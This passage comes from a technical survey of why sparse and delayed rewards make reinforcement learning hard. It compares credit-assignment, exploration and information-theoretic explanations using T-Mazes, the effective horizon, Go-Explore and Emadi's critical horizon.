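In Memory Maze, the agent collects coloured balls in a given order. It may need to remember the layout for thousands of steps, but it can reach the next ball and its reward in at most about 225 steps. Umbrella Length is close to the corridor where only the first door counts, with some random rewards added along the way. Episodic MuJoCo is a version of the payday corridor with simulated robots. Each movement still earns its usual reward, but the robot receives only the total at the end.

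Many benchmarks require both long memory and long credit assignment, so when an agent fails, it is unclear which was too hard. Ni and colleagues designed the two T-Mazes to separate them.

In the *Passive T-Maze*, the agent starts in a cell with a sign that shows whether the goal is up or down. It walks to the right along a corridor for T − 1 steps to a junction, then turns up or down. It gets 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1/(T − 1) points at each step where it is behind schedule. The best policy scores 1.0 on average, while an agent that forgets the sign has to guess and averages at most 0.5.

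A wrong move in the corridor brings an immediate penalty, and a correct turn at the junction brings an immediate reward. So c is 1 throughout, but the agent has to remember the sign for the whole episode. Without the penalties, c would be about T. An older T-Maze by Bakker (2001) had almost the same layout but no such penalty, so it tested memory and credit assignment together.

In the *Active T-Maze*, the sign is one step to the left of the start. The best policy goes left to read it, then walks right to the junction. Reading the sign brings no reward, and the schedule allows for the detour. An agent that goes right immediately also avoids all penalties, but it has to guess at the junction. Going left first has an expected return of 1.0 and going right first has 0.5, but their reward sums are equal until the last step, so c is T. Every later move on the best route has a c of 1, but because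 c is a worst case, the one step to the left raises it from 1 to T.

### Success at 1,500 steps, failure at 250

Ni and colleagues used these mazes to compare two kinds of neural network. An *LSTM* processes the episode one step at a time and keeps a running summary. A *Transformer* can use any earlier step directly and learns which ones are relevant. Both took the episode so far as input and learned with DDQN, a form of Q-learning for neural networks. Ni and colleagues tried one, two and four layers of each and averaged the results over ten runs.

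In the Passive T-Maze, the Transformers solved every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTMs began to fail at 250 steps, scoring below the 0.5 that an agent would get by guessing. In the Active T-Maze, both networks failed at 250 steps. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, but not in longer mazes.

The results were similar in *Key-to-Door*, a game in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings in a small grid. In the first phase, it can fetch a key. In the second, it collects apples, each of which brings an immediate reward. In the third, it reaches a door, where it is rewarded only if it has the key, so fetching the key brings no reward until then. A longer apple phase makes this delay longer, and both networks had low success rates when c reached 250.

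Adding layers helped the Transformers only up to a c of about 100 in the Active T-Maze and 120 in Key-to-Door, and four layers did no better than two. Grigsby, Fan and Zhu found the same contrast with a different Transformer agent in *AMAGO* (2023). Their agent solved passive mazes of up to 10,000 steps after changes to the penalties and the exploration schedule, but it made no significant progress on the active version. They explained that the choice of network does not change how Q-learning passes reward information back to earlier steps.

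### Other possible reasons for the failures

Ni and colleagues concluded that credit assignment was the bottleneck because they thought they could rule out memory and exploration. The Transformers had enough memory, since they solved much longer passive mazes. The agents scored above 0 in the active maze, so they were reaching the junction, and the penalties left little need for exploration.

But an agent can reach the junction every time without finding out that the sign is useful. To find out, it has to go left first and then walk right without a mistake, since the detour leaves no time to spare. The agents explored by taking a random action with a small probability, ε. In the 500-step maze, Ni and colleagues trained them for 4,000 episodes and lowered ε to 1/500 over the first 400. With four possible moves, an agent whose estimates favour going right would then go left first in one episode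 out of 2,000, or about twice in the remaining 3,600. In about half of the episodes where it went left first, it would then make a random mistake and miss the goal. It would go left more often in the first 400 episodes, but would make so many random moves that it would hardly ever reach the goal in time.

An agent whose early estimates happened to favour going left would not have this problem. For the others, one useful episode in a whole training run is very little to learn from, even with perfect credit assignment. *AMAGO* contains a similar warning about very long passive mazes, where the agent has to make every move correctly before its memory matters.

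The discount used in training is another possible cause. The mazes themselves have no discount, but Ni and colleagues trained the agents with γ = 0.99. At the first step, this reduces the half-point gain from going left to about 0.18 in a 100-step maze, 0.04 in a 250-step maze and 0.003 in a 500-step maze. These differences have to be detected among the network's own estimation errors. The passive maze does not have this problem because each reward or penalty immediately follows the move that causes it. This is still a difficulty with late feedback, but changing the training discount would change it without changing c.

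Key-to-Door is harder to interpret because it differs from the T-Mazes in more than c. The agent learns from images, and the apples add rewards unrelated to the key. Passive Visual Match has the same three phases, but the agent sees a colour at the start and has to choose the matching square at the end, so c is at most 18. Even so, the Transformers' success rates in long versions were close to the one in three expected from guessing. Ni and colleagues pointed out that a longer apple phase makes the final bonus a smaller share of the total reward. The same could have happened in Key-to-Door.

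### Later results with better memory

A long c is not enough to make these learning algorithms fail, because a better memory can help them succeed. Le, Do and colleagues (2024) found this in *Stable Hadamard Memory*, using a network that stores information in a grid of numbers and learns at each step which entries to strengthen and which to erase. They kept the learning algorithm the same and compared this network with six other kinds of memory in Key-to-Door, with apple phases of 250 and 500 steps. Their agent had a high success rate at both lengths, while the others, including a Transformer, learned nothing useful. It was also the only one to solve Visual Match completely at both lengths.

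Key-to-Door has a long c, and memory probably made the difference there because credit assignment needs memory too. TD learning passes information about the door's reward back through the value estimates for the apple phase. If the network's memory halfway through that phase doesn't include whether the agent has the key, the network has to give both situations the same value, and nothing specific to the key can pass further back. This is consistent with Ni and colleagues' analysis, in which the best policy for Key-to-Door needs only short memory, but predicting the final reward requires information from the whole episode.

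In *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also trained agents that succeeded beyond 250 steps, in their own versions of the T-Mazes. Their network encodes each step as a list of numbers and adds these lists together. It maintained its performance in active mazes of 200 to 600 steps. An LSTM did about as well up to 400 steps but worse at 600, and a Transformer scored lower than it did in the passive mazes. These agents also learned with DDQN, but they trained for 80,000 episodes, 20 times as many as Ni and colleagues used for their 500-step maze. Hwang and colleagues also changed the rewards and the information that the agent receives, and they reported the better of two runs. The failure at 250 steps is therefore not a fixed limit of Q-learning, but the two sets of results do not show which of these changes mattered most.

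Another approach is to show the agent which distant steps are connected. *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations* (2024) repeats the finding that Transformers do not improve long-term credit assignment by themselves. In its method, people mark pairs of steps in recorded examples where the later decision depends on the earlier event. This helped Transformers connect the steps, but an agent that learns from rewards alone has no such labels.

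Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, treat the failure in the Active T-Maze as a separate problem, which they call the observation credit assignment problem. In this problem, an agent must learn to look for information that it will need only much later. They propose to estimate how much an observation improves a later decision and to credit that improvement directly to the action that obtained it. Reading the sign raises the expected reward at the junction from 0.5 to 1, so the step to the left would get credit for 0.5 points (before any discount), without waiting for the information to pass back through hundreds of estimates. Strauss and colleagues proved that, with exact values, this credit never makes an action look better than it is. They have not yet implemented the method, and it would still need some episodes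 in which the agent reads the sign and later reaches the junction.

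## The view that sparse rewards are hard because trial and error seldom finds them

On the exploration view, agents usually fail at sparse-reward tasks because they rarely see the reward, and the delay before it arrives matters much less. In a 500-step Active T-Maze, for example, an agent might read the sign and then reach the goal only about once in a training run.

### One rewarded sequence

The jackpot corridor, which rewards the agent only for choosing the right door ten times in a row, is the clearest example. An agent with A actions and T steps has A^T possible sequences, and here only one of them is rewarded. With two actions per step, random play finds that sequence on average once in 1,024 episodes with 10 doors, and once in about a million with 20.

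Until an agent first succeeds, it has no credit to assign, so a better rule for assigning credit cannot help. *POPE* (2026) describes a language model stuck in much the same way on hard problems. Encouraging more varied output during training hardly changed the share of problems that the model got wrong on all eight attempts.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved how long this search can take in the worst case. They consider deterministic tasks, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, and count the steps an algorithm needs for an even chance of finding the best policy. With A actions and T steps per episode, an algorithm that tries a random half of all action sequences and keeps the best needs at most T × ⌈A^T/2⌉ steps on any such task (the brackets mean rounding up).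 For every algorithm, some task requires at least T × (⌈A^T/2⌉ − 1) steps. With two actions and ten steps per episode, the upper bound is 5,120 steps and the lower bound is 5,110.

No algorithm can do much better, as an example with 1,024 corridors shows. Each corridor has a different winning sequence, and the agent doesn't know which corridor it is in. A failed episode looks the same in every corridor except the one where the sequence just tried would have won, so each failure rules out only that corridor. Random play sometimes repeats a sequence, so it needs about 710 episodes for an even chance of a win. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs 512, a reduction of less than a third.

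### GORP and the effective horizon

Most tasks are far easier than the worst case. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. For the first 50 steps of the game, with three actions available, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ training steps, but two standard algorithms each solved them in under 1.5 million.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gap with a simple algorithm called GORP, for "Greedy Over Random Policy". It settles the agent's actions one at a time, starting with the first:

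1. List every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. Run m episodes for each sequence. In each episode, the agent repeats the actions it has already settled, takes the k actions in the sequence, and then plays randomly to the end (a random *rollout*).
3. Average the m returns for each sequence, and keep the first action of the sequence with the highest average.
4. Move on to the next step and start again.

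GORP does this T times, with A^k × m episodes of T steps each time, so it takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. Since m equals A to the power log_A(m), the total is also T² × A^(k + log_A m). The exponent is the *effective horizon*:

H_eff = k + log_A(m).

Here m is the smallest number of rollouts that gives GORP an even chance of finding the best policy, and k is the value that minimizes the sum. The worst-case bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with T, but the number GORP needs grows exponentially with H_eff, which may be much smaller.

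In the original corridor, looking one action ahead is enough, because the right door's average return under random play is one coin higher than the left's. With six rollouts per door, GORP chooses the correct door all ten times in slightly more than half of runs, so H_eff is about 1 + log₂(6), or 3.6.

In the jackpot corridor, the right door followed by random play wins once in 512 rollouts, so GORP needs a few hundred rollouts to find that the right door is better. That makes H_eff about 1 + log₂(512) = 10, the same as T. Looking further ahead doesn't reduce H_eff, because each extra action in the sequence doubles the chance that a rollout wins, which lowers log₂(m) by 1 but raises k by 1. When k = 10, GORP tries all 1,024 sequences once each, and H_eff is still 10.

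The payday corridor separates this view from the previous one. Paying the total at the exit raises c from 1 to 10 but leaves the returns as they were in the original corridor. GORP looks only at returns, so it makes the same choices and H_eff stays the same:

| Corridor | c, 10 doors | H_eff, 10 doors | H_eff, 20 doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | about 3.6 | about 5.2 |
| Payday | 10 | about 3.6 | about 5.2 |
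| Jackpot | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |

Laud and DeJong's HORIZON_LEARN does much worse than GORP in the payday corridor because it ignores everything after its planning window. GORP's random rollouts reach the exit and give some information, though noisy, about the first door. But delay within an episode can't slow down an algorithm that waits for the whole return. H_eff leaves out any slowdown that delay causes in other kinds of algorithm, such as TD learning.

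In H_eff, m is large when good outcomes are rare or noisy under random play, and k is large when random play is misleading. Suppose the left door in cell 1 of the jackpot corridor pays 15 coins immediately and forfeits the jackpot. The right door is still better, because it can lead to 20 coins, but under random play it is worth only 0.04. Even if GORP plans nine right doors in a row, it still picks the tenth at random and averages 10 coins, so it has to plan all ten before the right door looks better than the left. Laidlaw and colleagues use a task like this to prove that k can be as large as T, but nearly all of the benchmark tasks they examined needed only a very small k.

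Rewards along the way break a long search into shorter ones. Suppose a corridor has 100 pairs of doors, only one correct sequence, and a coin after every tenth correct door. GORP can try all 1,024 combinations for the next ten doors, so H_eff is at most 10. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that exponential growth in the number of steps also affects other algorithms. For any algorithm, some task with these values takes at least 511,000 steps. If the only coin came after the hundredth door, that minimum would be about 6 × 10³¹ steps.

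The calculated upper bound on H_eff for the first 50 steps of Freeway is 10.2. With that value, GORP's formula gives about 180 million steps, which is over a hundred times what the standard algorithms needed but much closer to that number than 10²⁵. A later section compares how well H_eff and other measures predict learning. H_eff as defined here applies to deterministic tasks, and *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends it to stochastic ones.

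### Learning to act well from random play

Laidlaw and colleagues developed GORP after noticing something odd in their data. They had built 155 deterministic benchmark tasks, of which 67 were based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen video games and 33 on small MiniGrid mazes. Episodes lasted from 10 to 200 steps. A program listed every state in each task, up to tens of millions, so they could calculate exact Q-values.

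In 104 of the 155 tasks, about two thirds, an agent would play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the *random* policy. It would never have to work out the value of playing well. They then ran PPO, a popular algorithm that gradually makes actions more likely if they lead to better returns than expected, for five million steps on each task:

| Is it optimal to be greedy on the random policy's Q-values? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
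|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

PPO succeeded in 77% of the tasks with this property and 29% of the others. In the 15 tasks without the property where PPO succeeded, looking a few steps ahead before the random play would have been enough.

The property is less surprising in tasks where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. In these tasks, an action's Q-value under random play is the chance of reaching the goal by luck. That chance is above 0 whenever the goal can still be reached after the action and 0 otherwise, so the greedy choice can never be a mistake. Laidlaw and colleagues proved this for all deterministic tasks of this kind, which include the 33 MiniGrid mazes. The property holds in 71 of the other 122 tasks, or 58%. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, proved a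 similar result for tasks in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state and is scored right or wrong at the end. They based a training method for language models on this result.

A task can also have the property and still be hard. The jackpot corridor has it, since under random play the right door is worth 0.04 coins and the left door is worth nothing. But an agent has to estimate these values from experience, and it will usually see only zeros for hundreds of episodes. Some of the 24 tasks in which PPO failed may be like this. H_eff accounts for this difficulty through m.

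### A better starting policy

GORP doesn't have to finish its episodes with random play. It can use any policy that gives every action some chance, and a better one makes success less rare. For tasks with a single goal, let p be the lowest chance that the starting policy reaches the goal after any action that leaves it within reach. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

H_eff ≤ 1 + log_A(ln(2T) / p).

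In the jackpot corridor, the chance p of reaching the jackpot is lowest after the first right door, when nine doors remain. For the random policy, p is 1/512 and the bound is about 11.6. For a policy that goes right 90% of the time, p is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the bound falls to 3.9. This policy wins only about a third of its episodes, which is often enough for GORP to find the right doors quickly. A policy that goes left 90% of the time would be far worse than random play, because after a first right door it would reach the jackpot once in a billion episodes.

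The bound can be loose. In one of the MiniGrid mazes, an almost empty room with a 100-step limit, p is about 1/729 under random play. The formula gives 8.5, but a more careful calculation gives less than 1.64.

Laidlaw and colleagues also started PPO from policies trained on human play or on similar tasks. The delay between action and reward doesn't depend on the starting policy, so delay alone can't explain why this helps. A later section discusses pretrained language models, the most important starting policies today.

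### Montezuma's Revenge

For years, the standard example of hard exploration was the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first reward, the player has to climb down a ladder, jump across to a platform, avoid an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN scored 0 after 200 million frames when it explored by occasionally taking random actions.

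One remedy was to give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), an agent with this bonus visited 15 rooms of the game Montezuma's Revenge in 50 million frames, while the same agent without it visited two.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) describes the developed form of Go-Explore, which took a different approach. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there. An ordinary agent has to repeat the whole route from the start each time, and random actions on the way often spoil it. After a second stage that trained a policy on the best routes, Go-Explore scored 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method. Ecoffet and colleagues also simulated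 a robot arm that was rewarded only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, but Go-Explore quickly found ways to reach all four shelves.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, improved on this by running 128 copies of the game at once, each played with mostly random moves. When the player in one copy loses a life, the algorithm replaces that copy with a duplicate of the highest-scoring surviving copy, breaking ties in favor of the one in the least familiar situation. Mhammedi and Cohan then trained policies that averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall, another game with very rare rewards. Go-Explore had scored just under 7,000 on Pitfall without game-specific knowledge.

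Duplicating the survivors helps because the agent no longer has to make every correct choice by chance in a single episode. Mhammedi and Cohan give an example in which a walker has to choose the correct branch D times in a row, and every wrong branch leads into a region full of dead ends. A single random walker succeeds with probability 1/2^D. In a large group, at each step, half of the walkers on the correct path leave it, but two thirds of those in the wrong regions hit dead ends. If duplicates of the survivors replace the lost walkers, the expected share of the group on the correct path is at least a quarter at every depth. The number of moves needed then grows only slightly faster than D.

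Duplicating walkers works only if wrong choices can be detected early. In the jackpot corridor, no walker dies and every cell looks the same whether or not the walker has already made a mistake, so there is no reason to duplicate one walker rather than another, and the worst-case theorem still applies.

### The reply from the delay view

A defender of the delay view can accept all this and point out that finding the reward once does not show which steps led to it. The agent may have wandered for hundreds of steps before reaching the key. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that A2C, an algorithm related to PPO, makes all the actions before a reward more likely, whether or not they contributed to it.

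*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) measured discovery and learning separately in DeepSea, a task similar to the jackpot corridor. The agent moves down a grid one row at a time and must make the correct move in every row to get the reward. In grids 12 rows deep, A2C found the reward in all 15 runs and reached it in 89% of episodes by the end of training. In grids 14 rows deep, it found the reward in 12 of 15 runs but reached it in no episodes by the end of training.

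So finding the reward was not enough, perhaps because one success changes a policy only a little. If it raises the chance of the correct move from 50% to 55% in each of 14 rows, the chance of winning again rises from 1 in 16,384 to about 1 in 4,300, and each run had only 12,000 episodes. Wrongly assigned credit may not have been the reason, since every move on the winning route was necessary and it was correct to make all of them more likely. An algorithm that saved the winning sequence and repeated it would have solved the task after one success.

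Mhammedi and Cohan report frame counts that seem to support the delay view more directly, and they concluded that exploration had become the easier part. Training a policy took 15 to 20 billion frames, while the ten exploration runs it learned from took 4 to 6 billion altogether (400 to 600 million each). But the training also had to do more than work out which steps mattered. The policy had to cope with random disturbances in the game, and it scored about twice as much as the routes it learned from.

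Still, the training method deals with delay directly. It starts the agent shortly before a reward on a recorded route and moves the starting point back as the agent improves. At first, only a few actions separate the agent from the reward, and by the time it starts further back, it has already learned to reach the reward from later points on the route.

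## The view that sparse rewards are hard because outcomes say little about actions

Adding a positive constant to every reward removes the sparsity from any task, but the best policy stays the same and is no easier to learn. For example, if the agent in the jackpot corridor also finds one coin behind every door, it gets a reward at every step. This brings it no closer to choosing the ten right doors, because the extra coins are the same on every route. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) use this argument in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* to show that sparsity itself does not make credit assignment hard.

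The argument works only under the unstated condition that all episodes have the same length. Every walk down the corridor takes ten steps, so an extra coin per step raises every return by ten coins. But suppose an agent gets 20 coins for leaving a maze and has up to 100 steps to do it. With an extra coin per step, leaving after 10 steps brings 30 coins and wandering until time runs out brings 100, so the agent now does better by staying in the maze than by leaving early.

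Arumugam and colleagues contrast the constant with a reward equal to minus the distance to the goal, which also gives the agent feedback at every step, but feedback that depends on what it does. They conclude that the real obstacle is *information sparsity*, meaning that the agent's actions carry almost no information about its returns.

### How much a return reveals about an action

They measure this with *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For an action A, a return Z and a state S, the measure is

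I(A; Z | S) = average of D(p(Z|s,a) ‖ p(Z|s)).

Here p(Z|s) is the distribution of returns from state s under the agent's policy, and p(Z|s,a) is the distribution after the agent takes action a in that state. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ and is 0 if they are identical. The average covers the states and actions that occur under the policy. A task is *ε-information-sparse* if this average is at most a small number ε for every policy the agent might start with.

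At the first door of the jackpot corridor, a random agent goes right half the time. If it wins, it must have gone right, so a win provides one bit of information about that choice. But it wins only once in 1,024 episodes on average. A loss provides almost no information, because it lowers the probability that the agent went right only from 0.5 to 0.4995. The return therefore provides an average of about 1/1,024 of a bit, or 0.001 bit, about the first door.

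The outcome can be more informative about choices at later doors. If an agent reaches the tenth door without a mistake, the outcome gives a full bit of information about its last choice, because the jackpot depends entirely on that choice. But a random agent gets that far once in 512 episodes, and the average per door across all ten is still only about 0.0011 bit.

The same calculation for the other corridors, again under random play, gives this table:

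| Corridor | c | Random episodes with any reward | Information about the first door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first door counts | 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Original | 1 | all | 0.077 bit |
| Payday | 10 | all | 0.077 bit |
| Thousand-door | 1 | about 1 in 100 | 0.007 bit |
| Jackpot | 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.001 bit |

The corridor where only the first door counts has the same delay as the jackpot corridor, but its return contains a thousand times as much information about the first door.

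The return can also contain little information when rewards are plentiful, which the exploration view does not explain. In a payday corridor with 1,000 doors, the agent gets at least 1,000 coins in every episode, but its return contains only about 0.0007 bit about the first door, less than in the jackpot corridor. An agent that plays randomly would need about 4,000 episodes to tell the two first doors apart as clearly as it could after 36 episodes in a corridor with ten doors.

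### What the measure leaves out

The original and payday corridors have the same score because the measure uses only the total return. It doesn't matter to the score that the agent in the original corridor sees the coins from each door immediately. The score also wouldn't change if the payday clerk helped the agent by putting the coins in numbered envelopes.

The mutual information between actions and returns also counts information that doesn't help the agent choose an action. Suppose one door always pays 10 coins and the other pays 0 or 20 with equal probability. We can tell from the return exactly which door the agent opened, so the mutual information is one bit if the agent chooses at random. But both doors pay 10 coins on average, so neither has an advantage over the other.

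How much an outcome reveals about an action depends on the policy as well as the task. If the agent in the 1,000-door payday corridor varies only its first choice and keeps the other 999 fixed, the total reveals that choice exactly, and the information about it rises from 0.0007 bit to a full bit. In the jackpot corridor, going right 90% of the time raises the information about the first door from 0.001 to 0.066 bit. Arumugam and colleagues point out that longer actions, known as *options*, can help in a similar way. An agent that chooses once between "left ten times" and "right ten times" gets a full bit from the jackpot clerk.

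Pignatelli and colleagues restate the definition with a maximum over all policies instead of only the initial ones. In the jackpot corridor, this maximum includes an agent that goes right nine times and then tosses a coin. That agent gets one bit at the last door, or 0.1 bit per door, about 90 times the average for random play. An untrained agent does not play like that, so the original definition better describes the difficulty it faces.

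Neither version has been tested much. Arumugam and colleagues left open how to use the measure in a learning algorithm, and Pignatelli and colleagues noted a lack of experiments on whether the divergence D, from which the measure is built, is a useful measure of credit. *IAPO*, a 2026 method for training language models, uses a related idea. It gives each token (a short piece of text) credit according to its mutual information with the model's final answer. It improved accuracy and shortened the reasoning by up to 36%. But information about the answer differs from information about the reward, since a token can strongly predict a wrong answer.

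### Separating low influence from delay

Pignatelli and colleagues also argue that researchers often confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones. They separate three properties of a task. *Depth* is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. *Density* is low when the outcome hardly varies with the agent's actions, except in a few rare cases. *Breadth* is the number of different routes to the same outcome.

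Depth and low density can occur separately, depth in the corridor where only the first door counts and low density in the thousand-door corridor. Low density arises either because the environment is so random that actions hardly affect what happens next, or because only a few states or sequences of actions lead to the goal, as in the jackpot corridor.

High breadth weakens the influence of single actions too, because no particular decision is necessary, but it tends to make a task easier. If nearly every route through a maze leads to the exit, an agent can succeed without knowing how much each turn contributed. So a task can be easy even when its outcome contains little information about each action.

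*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) separates the rarity of reward from its delay in a task where an agent has to move onto a target. The paper varies how few actions bring a high reward ("spatial" sparsity) and how much the reward depends on the final position instead of individual moves ("temporal" sparsity). When both were present, the rarity of good actions was the main cause of slow learning. When the reward depended on the final position, agents first learned to reach the target and only later improved their route. This is evidence against blaming delay alone, but it does not decide between the exploration and information views, because making good actions rarer makes success both harder to find and less informative on average.

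### The limit on a pass-or-fail score

Many tasks end with a single score of pass or fail. If the agent passes with probability p, the score contains on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

This is the *entropy* of the score. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the result is hardest to predict. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives 0.81 bit for an agent that passes two of eight attempts and 0.54 bit for one that passes one of eight. At a pass rate of 1% or 99%, the entropy is only about 0.08 bit.

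In the jackpot corridor, the score of a random episode contains 0.011 bit of information about all ten doors combined. The payday clerk's total can take eleven values and contains about 2.7 bits. This difference is one reason an agent can find the right doors in eleven episodes in the payday corridor but may need hundreds in the jackpot corridor.

In 2025, several writers applied this limit to language models. A language model first learns to predict the next token in existing text, which is called *pretraining*. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, estimates that pretraining provides up to 16 bits per token at first and about 3 bits later. A pass-or-fail score provides less than 0.0001 bit per token if the model writes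 10,000 tokens to solve a problem, and less than one millionth of a bit per token if the task takes a million tokens.

Dwarkesh Patel's *bits per sample* adds that the score contains very little information when the model usually fails. If an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, seeing the right word gives it about 17 bits. If it instead guesses and is told only whether the guess was right, it gets about 0.0002 bits per attempt.

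Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) used this argument to make a prediction about LoRA, which trains a model by adjusting a small set of added parameters instead of all the existing ones. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits, so even the smallest version of LoRA, with 3 million parameters, should have had ample room to store what the model learned. This version did as well as training all the parameters. The result is consistent with the estimate, but it would also be expected if the model needed only a small adjustment, however much information the scores contained.

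### Bits about the outcome and bits about the actions

These figures are upper limits, as Ord acknowledges. If a clerk ignored the doors and tossed a coin to decide whether to pay, his decision would contain one bit per episode, the most that a pass-or-fail score can hold, but no information about the agent's actions. Even when the score depends on an action, the agent may not know which one. In the corridor where only the first door counts, the payment contains a full bit about that door, but after one paid walk the agent still has ten doors that might be the one that counts.

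Not all the bits in pretraining are useful either. Much of what a model learns about the wording of internet comments won't help it solve equations, while its score on an equation is always relevant to that task. Ord and Patel both make this point, and *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al.) treats choosing which information to seek and retain as central to designing an agent that learns from little data.

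Reinforcement learning can improve a language model strongly in as few as ten training steps, which should be impossible by a simple count of bits. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that it works because the few bits from the scores are all relevant to succeeding at the task, while most of the many bits from pretraining concern other things.

As evidence, the essay reports that reinforcement learning works better than training a model to imitate its own successful attempts, even though imitation provides a training signal at every token. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the model generated those attempts itself, so they contain little new information beyond the fact that they succeeded. Most of the information in their tokens reflects the model's own random choices, so counting every token greatly overstates how much imitation adds.

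According to the essay, the shortage of information is real for an agent that starts from scratch. A pretrained model may need only a small change to go from succeeding occasionally to succeeding regularly, and a few relevant bits can be enough. An untrained model would have to learn language from scores that are almost always "fail". The number of bits per episode is therefore a poor predictor of learning speed unless one also knows how many bits the agent still needs and how many of the bits it receives concern its own choices.

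### Emadi's critical horizon

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) asks how much information about an early step survives until the end. Suppose a factory makes an item in many stages, and each stage has a 5% chance of turning a good item bad or a bad one good. After one stage, an item that started good is good 95% of the time and one that started bad is good 5% of the time, a gap of 90 percentage points. The gap is 81 points after two stages and half a point after fifty. Someone who sees only the finished items would need tens of thousands that started good, and as many that started bad, to detect that half-point gap.

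Emadi measures the difference between two distributions with the *chi-squared divergence*. For two pass rates p and q, it is (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)). Let Δ² be the divergence between the states that follow a good step and those that follow a bad one. If each later stage multiplies the divergence by at most η, a number below 1, then for a step t in a process of T stages, at most η^(T−t) × Δ² is left in the final outcome. (In the factory, η is 0.9², or 0.81, because the divergence depends on the square of the gap.)

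The number of outcomes needed to tell a good step from a bad one is at least 1 divided by what is left, apart from a factor for the error rate that one is willing to accept. This number grows exponentially with the distance from the end. Turning the formula around gives the *critical horizon*, the greatest distance at which n outcomes might be enough:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η).

Emadi's main example is a semiconductor process with 50 stages, 10,000 test wafers and Δ² = 0.2. If η = 0.85, the critical horizon is ln(2,000) / ln(1/0.85), or about 47 stages. The earliest stages fall outside this horizon, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. With η = 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, longer than the whole process. Doubling the number of wafers helps much less, adding about four stages when η = 0.85.

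Falling within the horizon is necessary but may not be sufficient. In one of Emadi's simulations, with η = 0.7 and 1,000 outcomes for each possibility, the formula gave a limit of about 26 steps, but the accuracy of a simple test dropped to chance at about 23.

### What makes the trace fade

Information fades in this model because different states lead to overlapping sets of next states. Distance alone doesn't make it fade. If only the first door counts and the clerk has a perfect record of it, η is 1 and no information fades, however many doors there are.

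The factor η also depends on the policy. In the jackpot corridor, an agent is either still on track or has already made a mistake. Under random play, half of the agents still on track make a mistake at each door, and by one of Emadi's formulas η is at most 0.5. With the same n and Δ² as in the factory example, the horizon is then no more than about 11 doors. If the agent goes right 90% of the time, the limit on η rises to 0.9 and the limit on the horizon to 72 doors. An agent that learns the last doors first can therefore bring earlier doors within the horizon.

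The theorem also requires that the state contain everything that affects later stages, that the two cases being compared differ at only one step, and that the policy stay fixed while the data come in. For a language model, Emadi takes the state to be the meaning of the text so far, so two wordings of the same equation count as one state. The experiments do not show how quickly information decays in real reasoning, because those on decay used artificial chains with a known η and those on language models tested other parts of the theory.

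The bound's most important restriction is that it applies only to tests that use final outcomes alone. A learner that also records the state after each stage may do much better. In the factory, it could estimate the 90-point gap at every stage from a modest number of items and multiply the fifty gaps together, without detecting half a point directly. TD learning also passes information back through intermediate states. Using intermediate states is harder when they seldom repeat, as in long texts, unless the learner can recognise equivalent ones. A later section covers theorems on how much separate scores for each step can save.

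### Parallel rollouts

Another remedy is to continue many times from the same point and average the results. If W rollouts have a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, Emadi shows that they are worth only

W / (1 + (W − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 500 rollouts are worth about 5, and no number of rollouts can be worth more than 1/ρ. In an experiment with a language model on school mathematics problems, the correlation was about 0.49, and 16 rollouts were worth about 2.2.

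This cap does not apply to every comparison. When an agent samples rollouts independently from one state, all 500 count towards an estimate of its success rate from that state. But rollouts from the same problem are correlated when the aim is to estimate an average over many starting points, because rollouts from a hard problem tend to fail together. The high correlation in the mathematics experiment may largely reflect these differences in difficulty.

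Running more rollouts from each starting point extends the critical horizon only logarithmically, even if the rollouts are independent. With η = 0.85 and 10,000 starting points, running 500 rollouts from each increases the number of outcomes from 10,000 to five million. The critical horizon rises from 47 steps to about 85 if the rollouts are independent, and to about 57 if their correlation is 0.2.

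## Which measure of the horizon predicts how hard a task is to learn

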